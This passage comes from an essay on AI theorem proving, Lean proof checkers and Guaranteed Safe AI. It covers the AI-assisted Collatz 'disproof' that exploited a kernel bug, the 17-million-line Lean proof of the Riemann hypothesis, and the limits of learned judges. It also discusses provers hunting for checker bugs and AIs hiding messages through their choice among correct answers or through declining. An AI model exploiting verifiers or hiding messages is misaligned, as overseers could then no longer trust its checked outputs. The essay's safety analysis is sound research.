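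At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. In competition, unlike in training, a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem. For questions that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

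AlphaProof proved three of the five problems, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants had solved. Each proof took two to three days. The two problems it missed were both in combinatorics. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold.

### Finding proofs without the checker

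A year later, AI systems did better without Lean. At the 2025 olympiad, Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level, and *AlphaProof at the IMO* reports a similar score for OpenAI's system. According to course slides by Boulay, Moulin and Chai, Gemini worked mostly in English and took less time than AlphaProof. Nobody had to translate the problems into Lean, and people graded the answers as they would a student's.

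A good enough learner needs fewer trials, and so fewer checks by a proof assistant. AlphaProof's training pointed in this direction. As the network improved, it needed far less search to solve the same share of problems. The final version solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 simulations each, which earlier versions could not match with much more search. Extra training similarly replaced look-ahead in Jones's experiments with Hex.

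The same has happened in research mathematics. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, of which only about 45% came with any Lean code. OpenAI's models evidently found many results that nobody had checked with a proof assistant. Three of the papers without Lean code depended on a sign error, and their authors retracted them. That is a small fraction of the total, but proof assistants catch this kind of error.

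Other systems in 2026 still used Lean throughout the search. *Who verifies the verifier?* describes a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes a candidate proof in Lean and uses the error messages in its next attempt, until Lean accepts a proof. It settled 9 of 353 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The timeline on the Lean website lists the system as AlphaProof Nexus.

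AI can also translate a known proof into Lean. In August 2026, a team of agents running Anthropic's Claude began writing a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The agents closely followed Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s. They wrote intermediate statements, checked each other's statements and proved them, finishing in eleven days. According to Anthropic, people wrote none of the Lean except the one-line goal.

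The result was 13 million lines long. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, has about 500,000 lines and took people about 20 work-years. The lengths aren't directly comparable, because AI-written proofs can be much longer than necessary. One such proof, about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, shrank from 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning.

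Sometimes Lean serves only to confirm a result that was found without it. Also in August, Claude found a new result about the zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers. Anthropic says Claude first wrote the result as an ordinary paper. Two of the company's mathematicians then studied the paper while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

### False proofs that passed

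For that purpose, a proof assistant has to withstand an AI that looks for ways to get false proofs accepted, whether or not anyone intended it to. Dalrymple said in July 2026 that he expected stronger systems to find ways around Lean. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance, that exploited a bug in the kernel. The conjecture says that if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number N with 3N + 1, every starting number eventually reaches 1. No counterexample had been found.

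*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how the bug worked. Lean users can define new types of data, including types nested inside others. For certain nested definitions, the kernel dropped part of an expression before checking it, so it missed anything invalid in that part. This let users prove False, a statement that should have no proof. Any statement follows from False, so the same bug could have been used to "prove" the conjecture too. Another programmer reduced the exploit to a few lines on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

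The false proof also passed nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language. Nanoda did inspect the part that Lean's kernel had dropped, but the version in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had already fixed. The proof relied on both this bug and the one in Lean's kernel. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

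De Moura concludes that independent checkers still help, since this false proof needed two different bugs in two programs. But they protect less well against a prover that searches for bugs than against accidental errors, because an AI that has found a flaw in each checker can deliberately exploit both in one proof.

Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants since the 1980s, was more critical. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He also thinks Lean's kernel does too much. In a system such as HOL Light, the kernel contains only a few basic rules, and developers use those rules to build features like recursive functions outside the kernel. This is laborious, but a mistake in such a feature can't produce a contradiction.

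Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity, with help from OpenAI's Daniel Selsam, had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, though the mistakes were found in a deliberate search for bugs, not through a false proof that someone had believed. His point about size still stands, because a larger kernel has more places for such mistakes.

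Flaws outside the kernel's logic can also matter. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) presented a nonsensical proof of a few lines that Lean marked as correct because of a bug in how it extracts part of a piece of text. He and his colleagues at the security firm Trail of Bits found the bug while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

By October 2026, Lean came with four extra checkers and a single command that runs a proof through all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Under heavy supervision, Claude wrote one of these checkers, con-leche, and a proof that con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. Lean's official kernel checked that proof. This is somewhat circular, but a kernel bug would matter only if the proof happened to depend on it. Another checker, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche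 into a different programming language, which protects against faults in the software that runs con-leche.

### How the Lean community checked the Riemann hypothesis

These tools soon had a harder test. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function lies on a single line, apart from some "trivial" zeros that mathematicians already understand. It implies the tightest possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

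*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge had drafted a prose version of the claimed proof with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. He instead released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no comments, and a four-page note that describes the mathematics only in fragments.

Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, to imitate a method that had already proved a simpler version of the hypothesis, and writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

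Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, goes further and doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. Claude's August result is some evidence for this, because the request that led to it had also asked Claude to settle the hypothesis, and Claude could not. Still, a failed attempt in August is only weak evidence of what a newer model could do with more computation. None of this affects whether the proof is correct, because the kernel's check doesn't depend on who had which idea.

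Eight days before the release, Buzzard wrote on Xena that people should ask four questions about any Lean code written by AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four the day after the release.

1. Does the formal statement match the real one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

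Buzzard illustrates the danger behind the first question with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon discover this mistake because nobody could prove the theorem, but they might miss a mistake that made a statement too easy to prove.

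In this case, people had written the statement before the proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had added it to Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces its two lines of code. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of s is 1/2. Without the exception for trivial zeros, the statement would be false, since −2 is a zero and its real part is −2.

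On the second question, dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and all of them obtained the same exported proof. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The third question matters because an altered definition would be easy to miss in 17 million lines. If a file redefined "zero of the zeta function" to mean something simpler, a theorem could have the right name but prove something trivial. Volunteers therefore put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and a mode of con-leche, showed that it exactly matched the theorem in Alpöge's code. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra axiom that assumes the conclusion.

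To answer the fourth, volunteers ran the exported proof through Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers written in different programming languages. The export contained only data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. The independent checkers were especially useful because Alpöge's code ran on Lean 4.33.1, which still had the bug Ilunga described. Claude had written one of the checkers, con-leche, so it was less independent of the proof's source than nanoda, but both accepted the proof. Williams (2026) observes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that every one of these programs would have to be wrong for the proof to be wrong.

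### What a certificate leaves unexplained

A Lean check certifies only the theorem in the code, which may differ from the one in an accompanying paper. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release and found that in around 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. When Buzzard wrote in November, many of the papers had not yet gone through all four of his tests, though he had no reason to expect failures.

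Similarly, a written argument can differ from its Lean version. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted that the company had fully formulated its results in Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. An AI can change an argument while producing code that Lean accepts, so a successful check does not show that the original argument was sound.

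Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can reliably resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. The task is formally harder than predicting whether any given program will ever stop running, which is already impossible in general. But this result covers all possible texts, and people can still check one short statement by reading it. If they have checked the Lean statement, a mismatch between the Lean proof and the written one doesn't make the theorem doubtful, but readers can't rely on the written proof to learn why the theorem is true.

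The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no written version. Maier notes that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain it from beginning to end. Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly. Torres reports that the mathematician Terence Tao compared three AI-assisted results announced that day by how "digested" they were, and ranked this one as the least digested because it exists only in Lean.

On the same day, another mathematician published a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Mathematicians could follow Masullo's argument but not trust it, while they could trust Alpöge's without being able to follow it.

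The lack of explanation matters more for some uses of a proof than for others. For someone who only needs to know that a program never leaks a password, a certificate is enough, provided the formal statement is right. A mathematician who hopes to reuse the ideas needs an explanation, as does an engineer who has to change the program and wants to know which parts the proof depended on.

### Rules of logic as built-in knowledge

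A kernel encodes human knowledge: people wrote its rules, drawing on more than a century of work in logic. But it does well on the test of whether the human-written part must grow with the task, because the same rules apply to the four-tactic proof about P and Q and to 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis. The rules are also exact, so by Rezende's criterion the bitter lesson applies less to them.

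The rules in a proof assistant's kernel, like those in a sudoku checker, don't improve with more computation, but a stronger prover can make more use of them. AlphaProof's scores rose with computation while its checker's rules stayed the same. When combined with a prover, the kernel therefore behaves like structure that uses computation.

Whether a stronger learner could do without the kernel depends on if people use it to find proofs or to decide which proofs to trust. The 2025 olympiad results suggest that strong systems can find many proofs without a kernel. Deciding which proofs to trust is harder, because a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may also be able to find the next kernel bug, and its own claim that a proof is correct is weak evidence. The Collatz case qualifies the claim that the human part stays fixed. The rules of logic didn't change, but the code that applied them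 needed repairs as AI got better at finding mistakes. A proof of correctness like con-leche's could make such repairs rarer, because it rules out a class of programming errors.

A checker also makes AI more capable, which may not be good for safety. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the methods behind the proof should work for anything people can definitely test, including attempts to make AI better at building AI.

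### What could make checking the bottleneck

Checking a proof currently takes far less time than finding one. Alpöge's note gives a timeline of about six weeks for the Riemann proof. According to Sutherland's table, nanoda checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche in just over three minutes on 64. Lean's official kernel checks an exported proof on a single thread. Maier reports that one such run was still going two days after the release, although the kernel had already accepted every file separately.

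That lead could shrink as AI writes longer proofs. De Moura mentions one existing project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says Lean's current method of using external checkers can't handle developments of that size.

Memory would probably become a problem before checking time. If time, file size and memory use all grow in proportion to length, con-leche would need a little over three hours to check a billion lines on the same number of threads, which is manageable. But the exported file would grow from about 62 gigabytes to 3.6 terabytes, and the memory needed from about 50 gigabytes to roughly 3 terabytes. De Moura's team is working on more compact files and on incremental checking, which examines only what has changed since the last run. More computing power would also help with these engineering problems.

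Reading the statements is harder to speed up. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is short because people had already defined the zeta function there. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. He also describes an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement relies on around 5,600 lines of essential definitions in a library that AI wrote. At 50 lines an hour, a person checking them carefully would need nearly three weeks of full-time work. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions.

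In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry about this kind of growth and warn that a rushed attempt to put all of mathematics into Lean would be more likely to do lasting damage than good.

Buzzard considers the proof the strongest evidence that the classification's definitions are correct, since a careless error in them would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. This reasoning is sensible for honest mistakes in a theorem that mathematicians already believe. It gives much less protection against a prover that can choose its own definitions to make the theorem easy.

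## Human knowledge in specifications and world models

Buzzard's worry about intricate definitions applies to software too. A checker compares a program with a specification, and people can get the specification wrong in ways that no proof will reveal. Even a specification for sorting a list of numbers can be wrong in several ways.

Suppose someone specifies a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in order. The program below meets that requirement, and the Lean theorem under it proves that it does.

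```
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem in_order (xs : List Nat) : (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores the list it receives and returns an empty one. The theorem states that, for any input, no number in the output comes before a smaller one. This is true of an empty list because it has no numbers to compare. Lean's name for that fact is `List.Pairwise.nil`.

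The specification must also require each value to occur exactly as often in the output as in the input, which Lean users write as `(mySort xs).Perm xs`. Requiring only the same length would let a program turn 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0. Requiring the same set of values as well would still let it turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 1, 2. The empty-list program fails the `Perm` condition on any nonempty input, so nobody can prove that it sorts. The first proof was valid, but the person who wrote the statement it proved had required too little.

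Even the full specification covers only the program's output. A program that meets it could still take years to sort a phone book, or could send a copy to a stranger.

Sorting happens entirely inside a computer, but to prove anything about a dam or a power grid, people also have to describe how the physical system behaves.

### The three parts of Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general form for such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann summarises it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The approach has three parts:

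- A world model describes mathematically what would happen as a result of anything the AI does.
- A safety specification describes which of those effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model, and provides a proof that others can check.

The AI's output reaches the world only after it has passed the verifier. In symbols, the guarantee is:

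P(harm | a, M) ≤ ε

Here a is what the AI does, M is the world model, and ε is the largest risk people will accept. Ammann's 2026 thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme also mentions a version that compares the AI's action with doing nothing. An AI that dispatches ambulances, for instance, could never keep deaths below a very low limit, but it could be required not to cause more deaths than doing nothing would.

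A small dam shows how the parts work together. Engineers assume that at most 50 cubic metres of water flow into the reservoir each second, that its surface covers one square kilometre at every level, and that the gate can release 60 cubic metres a second. In the world model, the water level changes each second by inflow minus outflow, divided by the surface area. The safety specification is that the level never exceeds 10 metres. A controller checks the level once a minute and fully opens the gate if the level is above 8 metres.

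The water can rise by at most 3 millimetres between two checks. Once the gate is open, outflow exceeds inflow by at least 10 cubic metres a second, so the level falls. This proves that a reservoir that starts below 8 metres stays below 8.01 metres.

An AI could have written the controller and the proof, but people had to supply the numbers for the inflow, the area, the gate and the safe level, and decide that these were the numbers that mattered.

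The world model only limits the inflow to between zero and 50, without predicting the rain. Ammann calls this a sound overapproximation, meaning that the model allows for everything that could happen and perhaps for some things that couldn't. She argues that for safety, it matters more that a model is true than that it is exact. Her post gives the example of a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees without giving an exact value.

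Guarantees also vary in strength. Some are absolute, such as a proof that two subsystems never run at the same time. Others limit a probability, such as a guarantee that a part has at most a 1% chance of overheating. The weakest kind, like the convergence claim for Scientist AI, shows only that an estimate would become correct if the computation ran for long enough.

One design in her post, the "black-box simplex" architecture, needs no proof about the powerful AI. An advanced controller runs the system while a simple one stands by as a backup. Before each step, a program checks whether the backup could still rescue the system two steps later, and gives the backup control if it couldn't. At the dam, a large neural network could hold water back until electricity prices rose, as long as opening the gate would still keep the water below 10 metres. A better network would earn more money with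 the same backup, so this human-written structure becomes more useful as computation grows.

### The claim that only proof can guarantee safety

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the stronger claim that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, will be safe and under control. They reasoned that a hostile AI will probably find and exploit any weakness, so a system without a proof of safety is likely to fail. But no amount of intelligence lets anyone prove a false statement, and checking a proof takes only cheap, reliable hardware.

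Their plan relies on "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Chips would run only this kind of software. Other devices would work the same way, so a terrorist trying to release a virus would need to get past design software, a DNA synthesis machine and a drone that each required a proof of safety. A higher set of rules would control how people change the rules, for example by specifying a voting procedure.

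Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into discovering an algorithm, specifying what the code must do, writing the code and proving that it meets the specification. They want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping them notice what they have left out. They also admit that some specifications are far harder to state formally than others. A rule that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials is quite easy, but "don't drive humanity extinct" is much harder.

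Whether the word "only" is justified depends on what counts as a guarantee. Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people have very good reason to expect safety, and their claim is about the second. An AI with well-trained values might be safe without any proof, as Dalrymple now hopes.

The Collatz "disproof" also qualifies their argument, because an AI that can't prove a falsehood may still find a bug in the proof checker.

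### Does the world model only move the difficulty?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds has spent much of his career on the gap between what people want from software and what it does. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million developers use. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he objected that Guaranteed Safe AI hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather list specific dangers and ask directly why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

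A simple calculation supports his point. Suppose a proof limits the chance of harm to ε if the world model is sound, and the chance that the model is unsound is δ. The overall chance of harm is then at most ε + δ. If δ is one in a hundred, this bound is about 1%, and reducing ε from one in a million to one in a billion barely changes it.

A freak storm might bring 80 cubic metres of water a second to the dam. Even with the gate fully open, the reservoir would gain 20 cubic metres a second, and the water would rise from 8 metres to 10 in about 28 hours while the proof remained valid.

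Andrew Dickson raised a similar objection in a LessWrong post that Ammann's reply quotes at length. His example is the onboard software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had formally checked that the software was free of certain internal errors, but this didn't show that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. Dickson expects guarantees about AI in the physical world to cover rough approximations over short periods at best. He also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

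Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, and gives several replies:

- Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. In Guaranteed Safe AI they are written down where people can examine them.
- A monitor can compare the model with what actually happens, and switch to a more cautious backup when the two disagree.
- A short guarantee can be enough if the system shuts down or enters a safe mode whenever it fails to get a new one in time.
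- Cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware can tie a proof to a particular machine.

In the comments on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He liked the idea of monitoring, but thought it would be pointless if anyone had a guarantee. However, if the guarantee depends on the model, there still seems to be good reason to watch for signs that the model is wrong. Monitoring would not be enough at the dam for a different reason. A sensor would detect an inflow of 80 immediately, but the backup can only open a gate that is too small.

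He also doubted that anyone could find overapproximations that are both sound and useful. The engineers could allow for the storm by assuming an inflow of up to 200 cubic metres a second, but the proof would then fail because the gate releases only 60. They would have to build a much larger gate or keep the reservoir so empty that the dam would be useless. Engineers can use long records of rainfall to choose a sensible number, but it's hard to say what the corresponding number would measure for an AI that talks to millions of people.

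### Proving that DNA is safe

The critics' favourite example is Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesis machine. Hatfield-Dodds thought that proving a sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

Ammann replied that nobody has to predict the whole course of an illness. To show that a virus can't infect people, she wrote, scientists could model whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 on their surfaces, this would take 90,000 small simulations instead of one simulation of a human body. Because the test is an overapproximation, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann acknowledges that her full plan for defending against such threats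 is beyond current abilities.

Her argument shows that a well-chosen specification can make an impossible proof very difficult instead, but also how easily human assumptions can enter it. For example, some viruses use two of their proteins together to enter a cell, and a test of one pair at a time might miss them. A specification that covers only infecting people would also permit a virus that destroys wheat.

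Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that engineers could verify that an automated factory makes only protective masks and can't make drones, instead of trying to prove that a genetic sequence is harmless. The specification would then describe machinery that people designed, which they understand much better than they understand cells.

### Short theories and local facts

Dalrymple's broader answer to Hatfield-Dodds is that world models can rest on scientific theories, and good ones are short. A graphics chip has billions of components, but the physics that explains it fits in a textbook. Likewise, he expects a superintelligence's designs, and the proofs that they are safe, to be far too complex for people to follow. But the proofs would start from scientific assumptions that he calls "barely comprehensible", and thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists could audit those assumptions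 with help from AI.

Such a world model might support a proof that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, but it would not be a simulator, and nobody could use it to forecast the weather 15 years ahead.

Neural networks could help with the calculations, because checking a proposed solution to an equation is often easier than finding one. Suppose a quantity y shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, so y′ = −y. A network produces a solution that starts at the right value, and a checker verifies that its rate of change never differs from −y by more than 0.001. The proposed solution is then never more than 0.001 away from the true one, regardless of how the network produced it. If the equation is y′ = y instead, errors grow with time, and the same check guarantees only that the error is at most about 22 by time 10. Ammann recommends the approach for fields with solid science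 and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots. This kind of error growth is one reason she favors such fields.

Dalrymple's argument is convincing for the laws of nature, which stay the same when engineers build a second dam, but less convincing for the rest of a world model. Engineers can't derive the largest inflow into a particular valley from physics, or the number of staff who will ignore an alarm at night. People have to find out such facts for each site, and the facts change. The human-written part of the model therefore grows with the number of places where people want guarantees, even if its scientific core doesn't.

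### Problems with only one answer

A correct answer can still be dangerous if the AI can choose among many correct answers. Dalrymple's example is a mask design that meets every requirement but includes a hidden engraved message. He proposes specifying the task so tightly that only one answer is best.

For example, a list of numbers has exactly one sorted version, so a program that meets the full specification for sorting can return only that version. But if a program sorts people by age, two people of the same age can go in either order. With 20 such pairs, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, correct answers. Which one the program returns can carry 20 bits of information, enough to spell a four-letter word. Requiring people of the same age to be listed in order of their identity numbers leaves only one correct answer.

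For the mask, Dalrymple imagines a ranked list of about 50 such tiebreakers, including the smoothest shape and the most uniform curvature. Nobody would otherwise care about most of them. The AI would have to prove that its design is the best and that no other design is equally good. Ammann points out that the AI could then convey at most one bit, by giving or withholding the answer. If uniqueness is too hard to prove, engineers could instead limit how much information the choice contains.

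An AI can send one bit per question by answering or declining, so over a hundred questions it could send 20 letters to anyone looking for them. A unique solution can also be unsafe if the specification is poor. For example, the single best mask might have a toxic coating if nobody thought to forbid one.

One comment on Ammann's post asked what share of economically valuable work could meet such strict conditions. The closest answer is Dalrymple's figure of 5% to 12% of GDP, a personal estimate that he gave without showing how he reached it. The figure also covers what people could specify in principle, given enough time. In practice, someone would have to choose the 50 tiebreakers for every kind of mask, valve and timetable.

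### Whether AI can write the specifications

Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI expect AI to do most of this writing. Ammann argues that the bitter lesson counts against hard-coded rules of thumb and in favour of learning and search, which an AI uses when it helps to build a formal model. This is a fair reading of Sutton when it comes to finding proofs. She reports that success rates on miniF2F, a test of formal theorem proving, rose from 26% to 63% in a year. AI has since proved far harder theorems than any in that test.

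AI-written software has advanced too. Ammann's thesis reports that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, which would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Such software usually comes without a proof, and she warns that the ability to verify code has not kept up with the ability to write it. But proofs are becoming practical, and con-leche, Claude's verified Lean checker, is already in use.

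Both tasks had a clear goal. A rebuilt toolkit has to do what the old one did, and logicians settled long ago what it means for a proof checker to be sound. So neither task shows that AI can decide what a new system should do.

Translating people's intentions into formal statements is harder to assess, because no program can check the result. Buzzard's count of mismatches in OpenAI's mathematics papers gives a rough idea of the risk. In about one case in eight, the Lean code did not state the paper's main theorem, even though mathematics has unusually precise language.

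Another idea in Ammann's reply is to have AI infer specifications from old code and its tests. This would save a lot of work, but it could turn an old bug into a requirement. If a payroll program has always rounded wages down, an inferred specification may require its replacement to do the same.

AI seems better suited to finding holes in a specification that people have drafted. Ammann suggests it could generate surprising consequences and counterexamples for people to consider. Given the first sorting specification, an AI could search for the strangest program that meets it and show the user one that returns the empty list. More computation would allow a longer search and reveal subtler mistakes, so this part of specification writing can improve without people writing more.

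But the search covers only what the model can describe. The dam's specification allows the controller to release 60 cubic metres of water a second without warning. That could drown people camping beside the river, but the world model doesn't include the river. An AI that knew about campers from its general training might still raise the problem, if it was honest and thought to mention it.

For this reason, Ammann does not want AI to take over world modelling completely, and she wants people to be able to audit the whole model. She expects trust to rest mainly on specifications and assumptions, so her programme funds tools that help people state what they want, look for hidden assumptions and trace who made each choice. The aim is for a small human team to supervise a much larger group of AI agents, but whether the team can do this depends on how much it has to read.

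Specifications include value judgments as well as knowledge. Choosing whether a town should accept a flood risk from a dam of one in a thousand or one in a million a year means weighing money against safety, and the people who live below the dam may choose differently from its owners. Ammann's programme funds research on how groups with different preferences can settle such questions. A stronger AI might predict what the residents would say, but its prediction wouldn't count as their consent.

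### Proofs about an AI's output and proofs about the AI

In most of these proposals, the proof is about something the AI has produced, such as a program, a mask or a plan for opening a gate. The AI itself can be a vast network that nobody understands. Proving that the network never produces anything harmful would be more reassuring, but much harder.

A simple method is to follow a range of inputs through the network. Suppose the input x is anywhere from 0 to 1, two artificial neurons each pass it on unchanged, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0. But the method tracks only each neuron's range, not the fact that their values are equal, so it gives an output range of −1 to 1. This range is sound but nearly useless, and the ranges tend to widen with every layer.

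In a common type of network, each neuron is either off, giving 0, or on, passing its input along. An exact method has to account for the possible combinations of on and off neurons. There are about a billion combinations with 30 neurons and about 10⁹⁰ with 300. Clever methods rule out most of them without checking each one, but large networks have many millions of neurons.

Hatfield-Dodds said in 2024 that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, was wildly beyond what verification tools could usefully handle. He added that the tools can't treat a network's numbers as ordinary real numbers. Computers round these numbers, so a proof that ignores rounding applies to a slightly different network from the one that runs. In one common format, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 comes to 100,000,000.

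Dalrymple's programme avoids the problem by using the large network only to design small networks that each do one job, which engineers would verify before using. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and expect that powerful proof-carrying software will generally not contain neural networks, because the networks' inner workings are too messy. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such software would be uncompetitive, since ordinary code is unlikely to match machine learning at what machine learning does best.

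Tegmark proposes letting a network learn first and then turning what it has learned into code. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, he described what he called a toy example, in which an automated method analyzed a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program for the algorithm the network had learned. His team then proved in Dafny, a language for verified programming, that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data.

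Addition is a favourable case because everyone agrees on what a correct sum is, and the rule fits in one line. If the same method extracted readable code from a network that recognises pedestrians, proving the code correct would require a formal definition of how a pedestrian looks to a camera, even in the rain or half hidden behind a parked van. Engineers trained a network for that task because nobody could write such a definition.

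## When more search against a learned judge stops helping

People can't formally define a harmful answer, just as they can't formally define a pedestrian, so a developer who wants an AI to search for safe answers usually relies on a learned judge. The judge's mistakes limit what any amount of search can achieve, and beyond some point more search can make the results worse. This is true even though the combination seems to fit Sutton's view, since both the search and the judge can use more computation.

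### How false acceptances limit accuracy

Suppose a share p of a model's answers is good. The judge accepts all the good answers, along with a share f of the bad ones. The chance that an accepted answer is good is then:

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and a judge accepts every good answer and 5% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepts the 100 good ones and 45 of the 900 bad ones, so about 69% of the accepted answers are good. On a harder task, where the model is right only 1% of the time, the judge accepts 10 good answers and about 50 bad ones, so only about 17% of the accepted answers are good.

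The number of answers sampled doesn't appear in the formula, so more search can't raise these figures. To make the accepted answers 99% reliable on the harder task, the developer would need a judge that accepts only about one bad answer in 9,800. (For an exact proof checker f is zero, so the formula gives 100% for any p above zero.)

The formula assumes that the judge never rejects a good answer. If it rejected half of them, the 69% would fall to 53%. The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent, with the same p and f throughout, and that the developer uses the first accepted answer or picks one at random.

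As with Dung and Mai's ten safeguards, a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two judges each accept 5% of bad answers and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 0.25% of bad answers, and the share of accepted answers that are good rises from 17% to 80%.

### Why the best number of attempts can be small

Some problems are harder than others, which makes extra attempts riskier than the formula suggests. Suppose a model is right half the time on easy problems and 1% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The judge again accepts 5% of wrong answers, and the model keeps trying until the judge accepts an answer or the attempts run out.

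| Attempts allowed per problem | Right answer returned | Wrong answer returned | No answer returned | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 3.7% | 70.8% | 21.8 |
| 4 | 47.0% | 11.3% | 41.7% | 35.7 |
| Unlimited | 56.0% | 44.0% | 0% | 12.0 |

The first few attempts solve most of the easy problems. Later attempts go mainly to hard problems, where most accepted answers are wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the developer should stop after four attempts, even if computation is free.

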